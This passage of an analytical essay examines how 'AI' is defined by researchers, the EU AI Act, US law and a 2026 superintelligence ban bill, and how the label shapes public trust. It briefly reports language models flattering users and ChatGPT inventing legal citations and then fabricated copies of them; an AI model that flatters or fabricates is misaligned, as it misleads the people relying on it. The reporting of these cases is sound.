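| Does it aim to match human intelligence? (Jordan) | Yes, at one game | No | Yes, at one game | Yes |
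| Is it applied statistics? (Chiang) | Hardly | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| What would be a clearer name? (Bender) | Chess program | Fitted line | Go program | Language model |
| Is it machine learning? (current usage) | Hardly | Yes | Yes, with search | Yes |

Deep Blue and linear regression are the hardest cases to classify. If "AI" means machine learning, linear regression is AI and Deep Blue is not, which is the opposite of what most people would have said in 1997. Hawley suggests that the intended use matters more than the algorithm, and this criterion handles both cases better. A regression used to approve or reject loans without human help has a better claim to be called AI than the same regression in a paper about leaves.

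Deep Blue does unexpectedly well on Pearl's question because it used the rules of chess to work out what would follow from moves that nobody had played. A regression cannot do this with observations alone. But Deep Blue knew nothing outside chess, so a causal model is not enough for intelligence unless it covers much more of the world, which is consistent with Pearl's request for a model of reality.

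AlphaGo needed both search and learning, which is a problem for anyone who wants to choose between them. It fits McCarthy's definition of AI, which allows any method, better than it fits his expectations about Go. In 2007 he called the poor quality of Go programs a "scandalous weakness". He thought Go was difficult because a player has to divide the board into smaller positions, analyse them separately and then consider how they interact. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol although nobody had programmed it to analyse the board this way.

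For the language model, nearly all the disagreement is about Pearl's question and about how much the description "applied statistics" leaves out. The proof doesn't settle either, but it does show that the model can do more than repeat what it has read.

### Words and capabilities

A dispute is about words if the two sides would still disagree after agreeing about everything the system can do. The dispute over whether Deep Blue was AI is of this kind. Its games against Kasparov are public and its design is well known, so no further experiment could show whether it "really" was AI. Chiang's preference for the term "applied statistics" is likewise a matter of wording that no experiment could settle.

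Chiang's claim that language models cannot become capable of reasoning can be tested against what the models do. Anyone who accepts that they solve unfamiliar problems has to give up the claim or redefine "reasoning". Pearl's argument combines a question about capabilities, whether a system can predict the effect of an action it has never observed, with a question of definition, whether it must be able to do so to count as intelligent. Jordan and Bender are mostly concerned with how the name affects researchers, funders and the public, which could also be studied, but not by testing the machines.

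People often conclude that a system isn't AI because it can't do something. When they say "that's not really AI, that's just...", a phrase Hawley discusses, they may mean that the system falls short of general human ability, or only that they now know how it works, which is no evidence that it is less capable.

### The altered Monty Hall puzzles

Around 2024, Haigh tested ChatGPT's capabilities with the Monty Hall problem. A game show contestant picks one of three doors. One hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch to the remaining door. The first choice is right one time in three. Otherwise, the remaining door hides the car, so switching wins two times in three.

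ChatGPT explained this perfectly. Haigh then changed a word or two to produce six versions in which switching does not help, and ChatGPT recommended switching in all six. In one, the host opens a door and reveals the car. In another, the contestant wants a goat and should stay, because the door chosen first hides a goat two times in three. In a third, there are only two doors, and the host opens the one the contestant did not choose, revealing a goat. The contestant's door must then hide the car, but ChatGPT still advised switching.

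Haigh concluded that ChatGPT was "just faking it" when it solved the original. That was a fair conclusion about the ChatGPT of the time. Later tests show that the problem outlasted that version:

- *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used "unpuzzles", well-known puzzles altered so that the answer becomes easy. All the models did significantly worse on these than on the originals, mostly because they had memorised the originals. OpenAI's o1, for example, answered one of them by referring to the solution of the original puzzle.
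- *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models. They were nearly perfect on classic logic puzzles but did significantly worse than people on altered ones.
- *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) included a Monty Hall variant in which the contestant should not switch. Several models still answered "switch". Across the altered problems, models that did not write out their reasoning first were among the worst.
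- *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models questions that sound like riddles but have literal answers. An invented example is "What has hands and can clap?", where the answer is a person, not a clock. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave up looking for a trick in the large majority of cases. Each of the other eight kept looking for one in more than a third.

*The Riddle Riddle* also has the clearest evidence about the cause. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the literal version. So memory interferes with reading the question, much as Haigh suspected. But the large difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other models suggests that this is not a fixed limit of language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance also fell least when Corrêa and colleagues disguised the names in their planning problems. Both 2026 tests came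 out in June, five months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so they may already understate what the best models can do.

People make the same kind of mistake. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the story is about Noah, and nobody concludes from this that they cannot reason. The models' errors show that a correct answer to a famous puzzle is poor evidence of reasoning, so there is good reason to test them on new problems.

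Such failures do not disqualify language models as AI. The expert system Mycin represented bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, doctors or death. McCarthy pointed this out but still listed Mycin among the applications of AI.

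## How laws define AI, 2019 to 2026

A company that sells a program like Mycin in the European Union today has to know whether the program is AI, because the EU's AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition. Lawmakers have had to define AI more precisely than researchers, who could leave its boundary vague. Most have defined it by how a system arrives at its results. In September 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that instead defines the systems it would ban by what they can do.

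### Researchers and policy documents

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft et al., 2020) surveyed AI researchers and compared their answers with 40 published policy documents. The researchers preferred definitions that describe what a system does technically. In the policy documents, 57% of the definitions compared AI with human thought or behaviour, for example by calling it "inspired by the human mind". Fifteen documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. The AI Now Institute at New York University used Russell and Norvig's four kinds of definition together as its own definition.

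Krafft and colleagues point out that technical definitions cover more of the systems already in use, while definitions that compare machines with people better fit hypothetical future ones. A formula that refuses loans doesn't think like a person but can still produce unfair decisions, and a law about humanlike machines might not cover it. The study compares two kinds of evidence, since AI researchers answered questions but Krafft and colleagues had to infer policymakers' views from documents. People who write for a general audience may mention the human mind because readers will understand it, but choose other words when they draft a law.

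### The OECD definition

The definition that most influenced later laws contains no comparison with people. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, included it in a 2019 recommendation on AI. As the OECD (2024) explains, its members approved a revised version in November 2023. Both versions begin with a "machine-based system", but they differ in what follows:

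| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" |
| What the system does | makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | infers from its input how to generate outputs |
| Kinds of output | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus content |
| What it influences | real or virtual environments | physical or virtual environments |
| What varies between systems | autonomy | autonomy, and adaptiveness after deployment |

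The addition of "content" and the change to objectives both suit systems that write text and make pictures. Developers who train a language model on people's ratings never write down the goal of flattering users, but the model may behave as if it had that goal.

The second row matters most for what counts as AI. Under the 2019 wording, the loan officer's two hand-written rules would arguably count, because they make decisions to meet an objective that a person set. The 2023 wording also requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. The OECD lists both machine learning and knowledge-based approaches among the techniques the term "AI" usually covers, and did not mean to limit it to machine learning.

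### The EU's change from techniques to inference

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with a definition by method. Software counted as AI if its developers had used any technique listed in an annex and it generated outputs for objectives that people had defined. The annex had three groups:

1. machine learning, including deep learning
2. logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems
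3. statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

This list would have settled many of the arguments in the previous section, because it covered Deep Blue, linear regression and language models. But the third group also covered much software that nobody called AI, such as a spreadsheet that fits a trend line. Lists of techniques also go out of date quickly, and the Commission had asked for the power to update this one.

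In December 2022 the member states' governments agreed to drop the third group, to separate AI from simpler software. The final Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has no annex of techniques. Its definition closely follows the OECD's 2023 wording, as Digital Watch had anticipated in *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation*.

Recital 12, one of the explanatory notes before the Act's articles, still names machine learning and approaches based on logic and encoded knowledge as techniques that enable a system to infer, but it no longer mentions statistics. It also excludes systems that rely on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". An expert system consists mostly of rules defined by people, so the recital seems to both include and exclude it.

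### The Commission's guidelines

The AI Act required the European Commission to issue guidelines explaining the Act's definition of an AI system. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025 and that July adopted the final version, which is on its AI Act help site. SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* notes that the Commission intends to update the guidelines as new cases come up. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

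The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the AI Act's definition into seven elements. A hand-written expert system, a linear regression and a large language model all satisfy six of them without much argument, which leaves the seventh, inference, to separate AI from other software. All three run on machines, pursue objectives, and produce outputs that can influence their surroundings. All three also have some autonomy, which requires only that a system generate an output nobody specified exactly. Adaptiveness is optional because the Act says a system "may" have it, so a model whose weights never change after release can still be AI.

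**A large language model** is easy to classify because the Commission lists models that predict the next token as an example of self-supervised learning, a form of machine learning in which the data supply their own labels. The Commission also mentions GPT technology as a way of generating content. The Act, however, distinguishes an AI system, such as a chatbot, from the AI model inside it, and has a separate chapter of obligations for general-purpose models.

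A hand-written expert system also usually counts as AI. The Commission's examples include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, a description that fits Mycin. But its guidelines also mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that rely on predefined rules, and don't explain how to tell the two apart.

The most plausible dividing line is whether the program combines its rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down for the case at hand. Mycin did this by chaining its rules together. The loan officer's program only checks two limits and carries out the matching instruction, so it falls under the exclusion. The Commission's list of AI techniques supports this reading because it includes "inference and deductive engines". This gives some legal force to the old sales claim that a product's AI lay in its inference engine.

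This reading has a weakness, because the Commission also writes that "infers how to generate outputs" refers to the phase in which developers build the system. People wrote Mycin's rules during that phase, and the program inferred nothing until somebody used it. The Commission evidently wrote this explanation with machine learning in mind, and expert systems fit it only because recital 12 names their techniques.

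**A linear regression used for forecasting** is the hardest of the three. Suppose a shop sold 40 tubs of ice cream on a day when it was 10°C, 60 at 20°C and 80 at 30°C. Least squares gives

sales = 20 + 2 × temperature

and a forecast of 70 tubs for a day at 25°C. The shop could instead always predict its average, which is 60. The Commission excludes forecasts of that second kind, and even uses a shop's daily demand as an example.

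The regression does more, since it learned from data how sales depend on temperature. On a plain reading of recital 12, this is machine learning, and the shop's program is AI. But the Commission names linear and logistic regression in a passage on systems outside the definition. It concedes that such models can infer, but argues that they do not go beyond "basic data processing". In a later passage, it excludes any system whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could achieve, even if the system technically uses machine learning.

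Under the guidelines, the shop's forecast is probably not AI, but the reasoning is poor. Four paragraphs after the remark about regression, the Commission defines basic data processing as involving no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage, but fitting a line to past sales is both learning and modelling. The passage on regression is also badly written and could be read to exclude only programs that speed up or approximate a regression. A court that started from the Act itself could easily reach the opposite result.

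The Commission suggests that use "in consolidated manner for many years" is one sign that a system does only basic processing. This comes close to writing the AI effect into law, because a technique would stop being called AI once it became familiar. But the Commission doesn't apply the idea consistently, since it still counts expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, and those date from the 1970s.

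The Commission treats search similarly. It lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques but excludes programs based on classical heuristics, although relying on heuristics once helped to mark a program as AI. Its exclusion covers, for example, a chess program that uses minimax and a hand-made scoring function. Deep Blue would therefore probably not be an AI system in the EU, while Samuel's checkers program probably would be, because it learned its weights.

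### How much depends on the boundary

The law firm Linklaters says in Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"* that the guidelines raise more questions than they answer. It doubts that this matters much in practice, because the Act's main obligations apply to a few categories, such as prohibited and high-risk uses, and the technology needed for those will often clearly be AI. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

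Lending is an exception. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and lenders have used logistic regression for this for decades. If regression falls outside the definition, a lender who scores applicants with a neural network must meet the requirements for high-risk systems, while a competitor who scores the same applicants with regression does not. Yet a wrongful refusal harms an applicant just as much when it comes from a regression. The best defence of the exclusion is that a loan officer can read and question a regression's weights, and that other laws on lending and data protection still apply. These are reasons to impose lighter requirements on such systems, but the definition can only include or exclude them.

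### The US definition

Congress defined AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. The definition's first sentence is almost identical to the OECD's 2019 wording, including the phrase "human-defined objectives". The second sentence describes a system that perceives an environment, turns its perceptions into models through automated analysis, and uses those models to formulate options.

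These steps also came from the OECD, whose experts had written in 2019 that the models could be built automatically or "manually". Congress left out the second possibility. This is a small change, but on a literal reading it makes expert systems doubtful cases, because people wrote their models of the subject by hand. A regression fits well, since the computer derives the line from the data and uses it to forecast. For these two programs, the US definition seems to give the opposite answers to the Commission's guidelines:

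| Program | EU draft of 2021 | EU Act, as the Commission explains it | US definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system that combines rules | AI | AI | Doubtful |
| Linear regression for forecasting | AI | Probably not AI | AI |
| Minimax chess program | AI | Not AI | Doubtful |
| Large language model | AI | AI | AI |

Fewer people have had reason to argue about what the American definition covers, because Congress wrote it for a law that coordinates federal research rather than one that regulates products. Congress had taken a different approach in a 2018 defence law, which gave five alternative definitions, including systems "designed to think or act like a human" and systems "designed to act rationally". These resemble the categories in Russell and Norvig's table.

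### Defining AI by what it can do

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. It sorts systems in three ways:

- **Artificial superintelligence**, which the bill would ban permanently. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes two alternative tests. A system qualifies if it outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
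- **Systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic"**, meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would ban any system that has even one.
- **Advanced AI**, meaning systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations. Work on these would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Developers can count these operations fairly easily, but the count doesn't measure what the model can do, and better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

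The first two categories don't depend on technique. A program with a million hand-written rules would be illegal if it could do what the bill describes. This avoids the EU's trouble with regression, which is clearly not superintelligence, but it brings back the comparison with people that Krafft and colleagues found in policy documents. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar issued before they introduced the bill, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, whereas Stan and Cappelletti describe the bill itself as covering systems that exceed it. The summary also doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or with the best specialist in each field, though a language model could match the average person years before it matched the specialists.

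Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that the precursor clause covers systems already in use. The first trait it lists is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. When they announced the bill, its sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, which is another listed trait. Under the bill, nobody could legally develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system. Reason concedes that what counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the clause also covers automating research, without that qualifier.

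Casar had told reporters in September, two months before that article, that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The bill would indeed not pause smaller systems, but Reason's objection was to the ban on precursor traits, not the pause. The sponsors' summary partly answers this objection. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as unauthorised cyberattacks, and would require only superintelligence itself to be destroyed, so a company might be able to keep a model once it could no longer carry out such attacks. Removing the ability to speed up AI research would be much harder, because that depends on general skill at programming and mathematics.

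Reason is therefore probably right about what the clause covers, but the sponsors wrote the bill because they consider current models dangerous, so they may not regard this as a mistake. Krafft and colleagues had worried that definitions based on human ability would apply only to future machines, but six years later the main complaint about such a definition was that it covered existing ones.

The meaning of "superintelligence" may also change. In the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump said he would use the word for AI in general, because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". In November Casar called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. The narrower bill would need to define that term, since the September bill uses it once without defining it.

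## The AI label in marketing and public opinion, 2017 to 2026

President Trump's remark that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" is a guess about how people react to the word. Many companies have guessed the opposite and put "AI" on their products to make them more attractive. US regulators have punished some of these companies for false claims. Researchers have tested the label's effect by describing the same system under different names. In these experiments, calling a system "AI" usually improves its reputation less than sellers seem to expect, and sometimes harms it.

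### The 2019 review of European start-ups

The best-known figure about misuse of the label comes from *The State of AI 2019*, a report by the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures. The firm's staff individually reviewed the activities, focus and funding of 2,830 "purported AI startups" in 13 European countries. They found evidence of AI that was "material to a company's value proposition" in 1,580 of them, or 56%, and found no such evidence in the other 44%.

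Later accounts stated the finding more strongly. The firm's announcement, reproduced in Cambridge Network's *New research identifies ‘the age of the AI entrepreneur’*, says that 40% of "AI" companies show "little evidence of AI". The technology site The Verge reported in its headline that 40% "don't actually use AI". *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) then cited The Verge to support the statement that many European companies claimed to use AI in their products but never had.

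MMC's test doesn't support the stronger versions of the claim. A company would fail the test if it used machine learning only for a minor feature, and might fail if it used AI but published little about how its product worked. It is also unclear who called these companies AI start-ups. The review's charts cite databases such as Crunchbase and Tracxn, so in some cases a database may have applied the label without the company claiming it.

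The label was also more informative than the headlines implied. MMC estimated that AI was central to the business of one in twelve new European start-ups. Among start-ups labelled AI, it was central to more than half. The label alone therefore gave investors good reason to think AI was more likely than usual to be central to a company's business, but not to assume that it was.

MMC also found that AI companies raised larger sums than others, which it attributed to the nature of the technology and plentiful capital. This doesn't show how much the label itself affects investment. A better test would compare funding for the 1,250 companies that were labelled AI but lacked the technology with funding for similar start-ups that had neither.

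### AI washing and US regulators

False or exaggerated claims to use AI are called AI washing. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursues companies that mislead investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues those that mislead customers. Neither agency needs a legal definition of AI to bring these cases, because the laws they enforce prohibit deceptive statements on any subject.

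In March 2024 the SEC announced its first two AI-washing settlements. The investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a total of $400,000. Delphia had told clients that it used their personal data to make its AI better at picking investments, but according to the SEC, the company had never developed that ability. In September 2024 the FTC announced five AI cases together, including one against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer." The FTC said the company had never tested whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer.

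Two cases from 2025 show how a product can contain AI and still be sold deceptively.

Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that took spoken orders at drive-throughs. The company claimed that one version eliminated the need for people to take orders. In January 2025 the SEC found that the vast majority of orders taken by that version had needed human help. Presto had also failed to disclose that another company owned and operated the speech recognition in the first units it deployed.

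Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, which it advertised as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC said independent tests had found it 53% accurate on general text, barely better than a coin toss. Workado had claimed to have trained the model on a wide range of writing, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, the model had learned to classify only academic writing.

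In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of the shopping app Nate of raising more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors said that workers overseas had completed them by hand and that the true rate of automation was effectively zero.

In all these cases the agencies objected to claims about what a product did. No case depended on whether a method such as regression deserves to be called AI, so a company that sells a linear regression as "AI" probably has little to fear from them if it predicts as well as advertised. The cases can't show how common AI washing is, because the agencies choose which companies to pursue.

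### What Americans called AI in 2018

Companies' use of the label matters less if the public applies it differently. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults. They randomly assigned each person the term AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, without defining it, and asked which of ten products used that technology. In the researchers' view, all ten used AI or machine learning.

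Among people given the term "AI", GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports, majorities selected the following:

| Product | Share who said it uses AI |
|---|---|
| Social robots | 64% |
| Virtual assistants, such as Siri | 63% |
| Driverless cars | 56% |
| Smart speakers | 55% |
| Autonomous drones | 54% |

Most chose products that talk, move or drive, but not Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, or recommendations from Netflix and Amazon.

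These percentages are probably too low. Of the people given the word "robotics", only 62% selected social robots and 68% selected industrial robots, although both have "robots" in their names. About a third of respondents therefore missed answers that should have been obvious, and those who finished the survey unusually quickly or slowly missed more. By that standard, 63% for virtual assistants is close to the highest percentage the survey could have produced.

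GovAI's *Appendix C* reports that the choice of term changed people's answers for nine of the ten products. But that test compared all four terms together, and much of the difference may come from "automation" and "robotics". People given "automation" selected about one more product than people given "AI", while people given "machine learning" selected almost exactly as many as those given "AI". These totals don't suggest that the public thought of machine learning as narrower than AI, though they could hide differences between products. Many people may have been guessing. In a British survey from the year before, only 9% of people had heard of machine learning.

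Besides inattention, Zhang and Dafoe suggested that the figures were low because people may not have known that the products used AI, or may have stopped calling them AI once they became familiar, which is the AI effect. Ignorance seems the simpler explanation for film recommendations, since there is little evidence that the public ever considered them AI. To show an AI effect, researchers would have to ask about the same products over several years and find fewer respondents calling them AI.

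In another part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe randomly varied whether people read that "AI", "robots", or "AI and robots" required careful management. More than eight in ten agreed overall, and the wording made no detectable difference. The question is a poor test of wording, though, because such high agreement leaves little room for the choice of term to matter.

### One system under different names

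Langer and colleagues tested the label most directly. In their first experiment, 397 people recruited online, most of them British, each answered questions about one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "machine learning". They rated how human-like the technology was, using statements such as it "has intentions", and how competent it was, using statements such as it "has great potential".

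In the second experiment, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system evaluated his performance by analysing the content and tone of his calls with customers. In the other, it assigned him a piece of factory equipment to check. Within each version, the descriptions were identical except for the name of the system, which was replaced by the word "manager" in a comparison group. People then rated how much they trusted the system to do the job well.

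| Term | Human-likeness (1 to 5) | Competence (1 to 5) | Trust to evaluate Chris (1 to 7) | Trust to assign his work (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 4.01 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 1.97 | 3.74 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 1.82 | 3.71 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 4.10 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Machine learning | 2.09 | 3.69 | not tested | not tested |
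| Robot | 1.90 | 3.85 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.44 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Manager (a person) | not tested | not tested | 4.61 | 5.38 |

"Artificial intelligence" had the highest score for human-likeness, but the score was below the midpoint of the scale, so on average people disagreed that AI had intentions, beliefs or desires. It scored no higher for competence than "computer program". Each term had only about 40 raters, but the margin of error is small enough to rule out an advantage for "AI" over "computer program" of much more than a tenth of a point. "AI" scored higher for competence than "machine learning" and "statistical model", so whether it makes a system sound more capable depends on which name it replaces.

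Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The gap in competence between "AI" and "machine learning" is 0.32 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.52, so

d = 0.32 / 0.52 ≈ 0.6

People trusted "AI" least to judge Chris's work. The gap between "AI" and "sophisticated statistical model" had an effect size (d) of almost 1, which is very large for a change of name. But "sophisticated" is praise, and no other term had an adjective like it, so that word may explain some of the gap. The gap between "AI" and "algorithm" was about half as large, and would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for comparing five terms with "AI". People trusted "computer program" hardly more than "AI".

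The pattern did not hold for assigning work, where the statistical model scored lowest. Langer and colleagues suggest that people notice the name more when they are already uneasy about a machine doing the job. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and two tasks are too few to test it.

The first experiment also asked whether each system would do better or worse than a person at 13 tasks, and the ten terms made no significant difference to the ratings. The task mattered far more. On a five-point scale, ratings were 1.8 points higher for predicting the weather than for diagnosing mental illness, while the largest gap between "AI" and any other term was 0.14. Langer and colleagues point out that the comparison with a person may have led participants to think of every system simply as "not a human".

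Langer and colleagues also argue that wording can make studies fail to replicate. Their second experiment repeated part of a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, who had called her system an "algorithm" and found no significant difference between people's trust in it and in a manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or "robot", but participants trusted it significantly less than a manager when it was called "AI", an "algorithm" or either of two other terms. Because the two studies disagreed even on "algorithm", something besides wording must explain that difference, perhaps the samples or chance.

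All these answers come from people who judged the system by a brief description and never used it. They also date from before ChatGPT's release, when fewer people could base their idea of AI on a product they had tried.

### Product descriptions and disclosure labels

Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes experiments with more than 1,000 American adults. In one, two groups read descriptions of a television that were identical except that only one included the term "artificial intelligence". Products described as using AI were consistently less popular. The effect was stronger for products that people saw as risky, such as medical devices.

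Mesut Cicek, who led the research, says that mentioning AI lowers emotional trust, which makes people less willing to buy. The statistics fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the researchers controlled who saw the term "AI" but not how much trust each person felt. Someone who dislikes a product for another reason may also report less trust in it.

The comparison is also between a product described with the word "AI" and one described without it. The word gives shoppers information about the product, and they may reasonably wonder whether a television with AI will record conversations or need more updates. The result may therefore reflect the features people expect from AI more than their reaction to the name.

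Companies that use the term "AI" even though it puts shoppers off may have investors or business customers in mind. The agency SHIFT's clients wanted it for their plans as well as their products. The experiments also measured what people said they would buy, not what they bought, and shoppers may behave differently in a shop.

More recent experiments have mostly studied labels that disclose the use of AI. They compare AI with a person or with no label, not with another name for the same system, so they do not replicate Langer and colleagues' work.

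*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) varied both the actual source of health information and the source named on its label. Average trust was 3.80 when the label named human professionals and 3.67 when it named AI, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. People had the most trust in language-model text labeled as human-written and the least in human text labeled as AI-written, so they apparently preferred the model's writing even though the AI label lowered their trust.

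*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found a similar penalty. The label also made people less interested in the policy a text described, but had no significant effect on whether they supported it. When the researchers drew attention to the use of AI in writing beforehand, the label reduced perceived accuracy less. This suggests that part of the penalty came from surprise. If so, the penalty should shrink as AI-written text becomes ordinary.

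*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Some saw a notice that it was AI, others saw stronger warnings, and a control group saw no label. The plain notice did not significantly change any measure of how people saw the chatbot (every effect was below d = 0.08). A warning that the chatbot was sycophantic lowered moral trust by d = 0.18, but the warnings did little to reduce the influence of its advice.

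By 2026 most people who typed a message and got an instant reply would have guessed that it came from AI, whether or not a notice said so. The study therefore shows that the word "AI" adds little when people can already tell that a product uses it, but not that the word has lost its effect in general.

### ELIZA

People attributed understanding to computer programs long before companies sold chatbots as AI. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published a description of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. In its most famous version, it played the kind of psychotherapist who mostly reflects patients' statements back to them. The role suited the program because such a therapist can keep a conversation going without knowing anything about the world.

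ELIZA looked for keywords and applied a rule attached to the one it found. One rule applied to any sentence containing "you", then some words, then "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", the program did the following:

1. It split the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
2. It discarded everything except the third part, "hate".
3. It put that part into a ready-made frame, producing "What makes you think I hate you?"

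The rule also works with an invented verb. If someone types "you grommet me", it produces "What makes you think I grommet you?" Other rules ignore most of the sentence. In Bender's example, the word "everybody" could lead the program to ask who in particular the person was thinking of.

Weizenbaum was shocked by how people reacted to ELIZA. He later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so that she could talk to it alone. This is only one anecdote, and wanting privacy is not the same as believing that a program understands. Fluent, personal replies were apparently enough to prompt her request. It is hard to attribute her request to the label, because she knew that ELIZA was a computer program, and Weizenbaum called it "a computer program" in the title of his paper.

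### From the name to the belief

People can overestimate a system that isn't called "AI", as they did with ELIZA, but writers have suggested several ways the word could make this more likely.

Bender argues that scientists who speak of artificial intelligence draw on their audience's familiarity with machines in science fiction, and Thomas Haigh makes the same argument about companies. Langer and colleagues' results only partly fit this argument. "AI" seemed more human-like than "computer program", as predicted, but "robot" scored much lower than "AI", although robots have minds and motives in at least as many stories. People may have pictured factory machines or vacuum cleaners instead of fictional robots. If so, experience with real robots had weakened the fictional associations, and the same could happen to "AI" as people use the technology more.

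Another possible cause is the use of human words for what machines do, which Ted Chiang criticized in the case of "learn" and "understand". "Machine learning", which contains such a word, scored higher for human-likeness than "computer program" but lower than "AI". The higher score than "computer program" only weakly supports this explanation, because the terms also differ in other ways. "Decision support system" contains no such word but scored almost as high as "AI", perhaps because some people imagined a team of advisers.

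*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from members of the public. People who thought of it as a "friend" or "assistant" tended to trust it more, and warm, human-like metaphors had rapidly become more common. This is a correlation, and the cause could run either way, since people who have had good experiences with a chatbot may start to call it a friend. In Langer and colleagues' second experiment, by contrast, participants trusted the system least to judge Chris when it had the most human-like name. A friendly helper and a supervisor who listens to every call are both human-like, so how a system's role makes people feel may matter more than whether they compare it to a person.

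The third suggestion, which Bender also makes, is that when many products share one name, the success of one can improve the reputation of the rest. Someone who reads that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis may expect more from a program that screens job applicants, although the two may have little in common. This requires people to believe that both are AI. In 2018 most Americans did not class translation and film recommendations as AI, so those products could hardly have benefited. The effect may have become stronger now that sellers put the label on many more products, but none of these experiments has tested it. Researchers could do so by telling people about an AI success in one area and then asking them to rate an unrelated product, after telling half of them that it also uses AI.

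### Does the label prime users?

Haigh wrote in Communications of the ACM around 2024 that calling language models AI "primes customers to believe they have capabilities they lack". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Films and books have taught people that an intelligent computer is powerful, rational and attached to facts. HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*, boasts that no computer of its model has ever made a mistake.
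2. Companies call language models artificial intelligence.
3. Users therefore assume that ChatGPT has understood their question, looked up the facts and combined them into an answer.
4. ChatGPT did none of this when it appeared, so users believed false answers.

Haigh's example is Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer who submitted a legal brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the opposing lawyers could not find them, Schwartz asked ChatGPT for copies, and it made those up too.

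The case shows that a user believed ChatGPT had abilities it lacked, but it does not show that the term "artificial intelligence" caused his mistake. Schwartz told the judge in 2023 that he had taken ChatGPT for a kind of super search engine. If so, he expected it to retrieve real documents as search engines do, and he might have made the same mistake even if everyone had called it a language model. Its confident tone and properly formatted citations would have been just as misleading.

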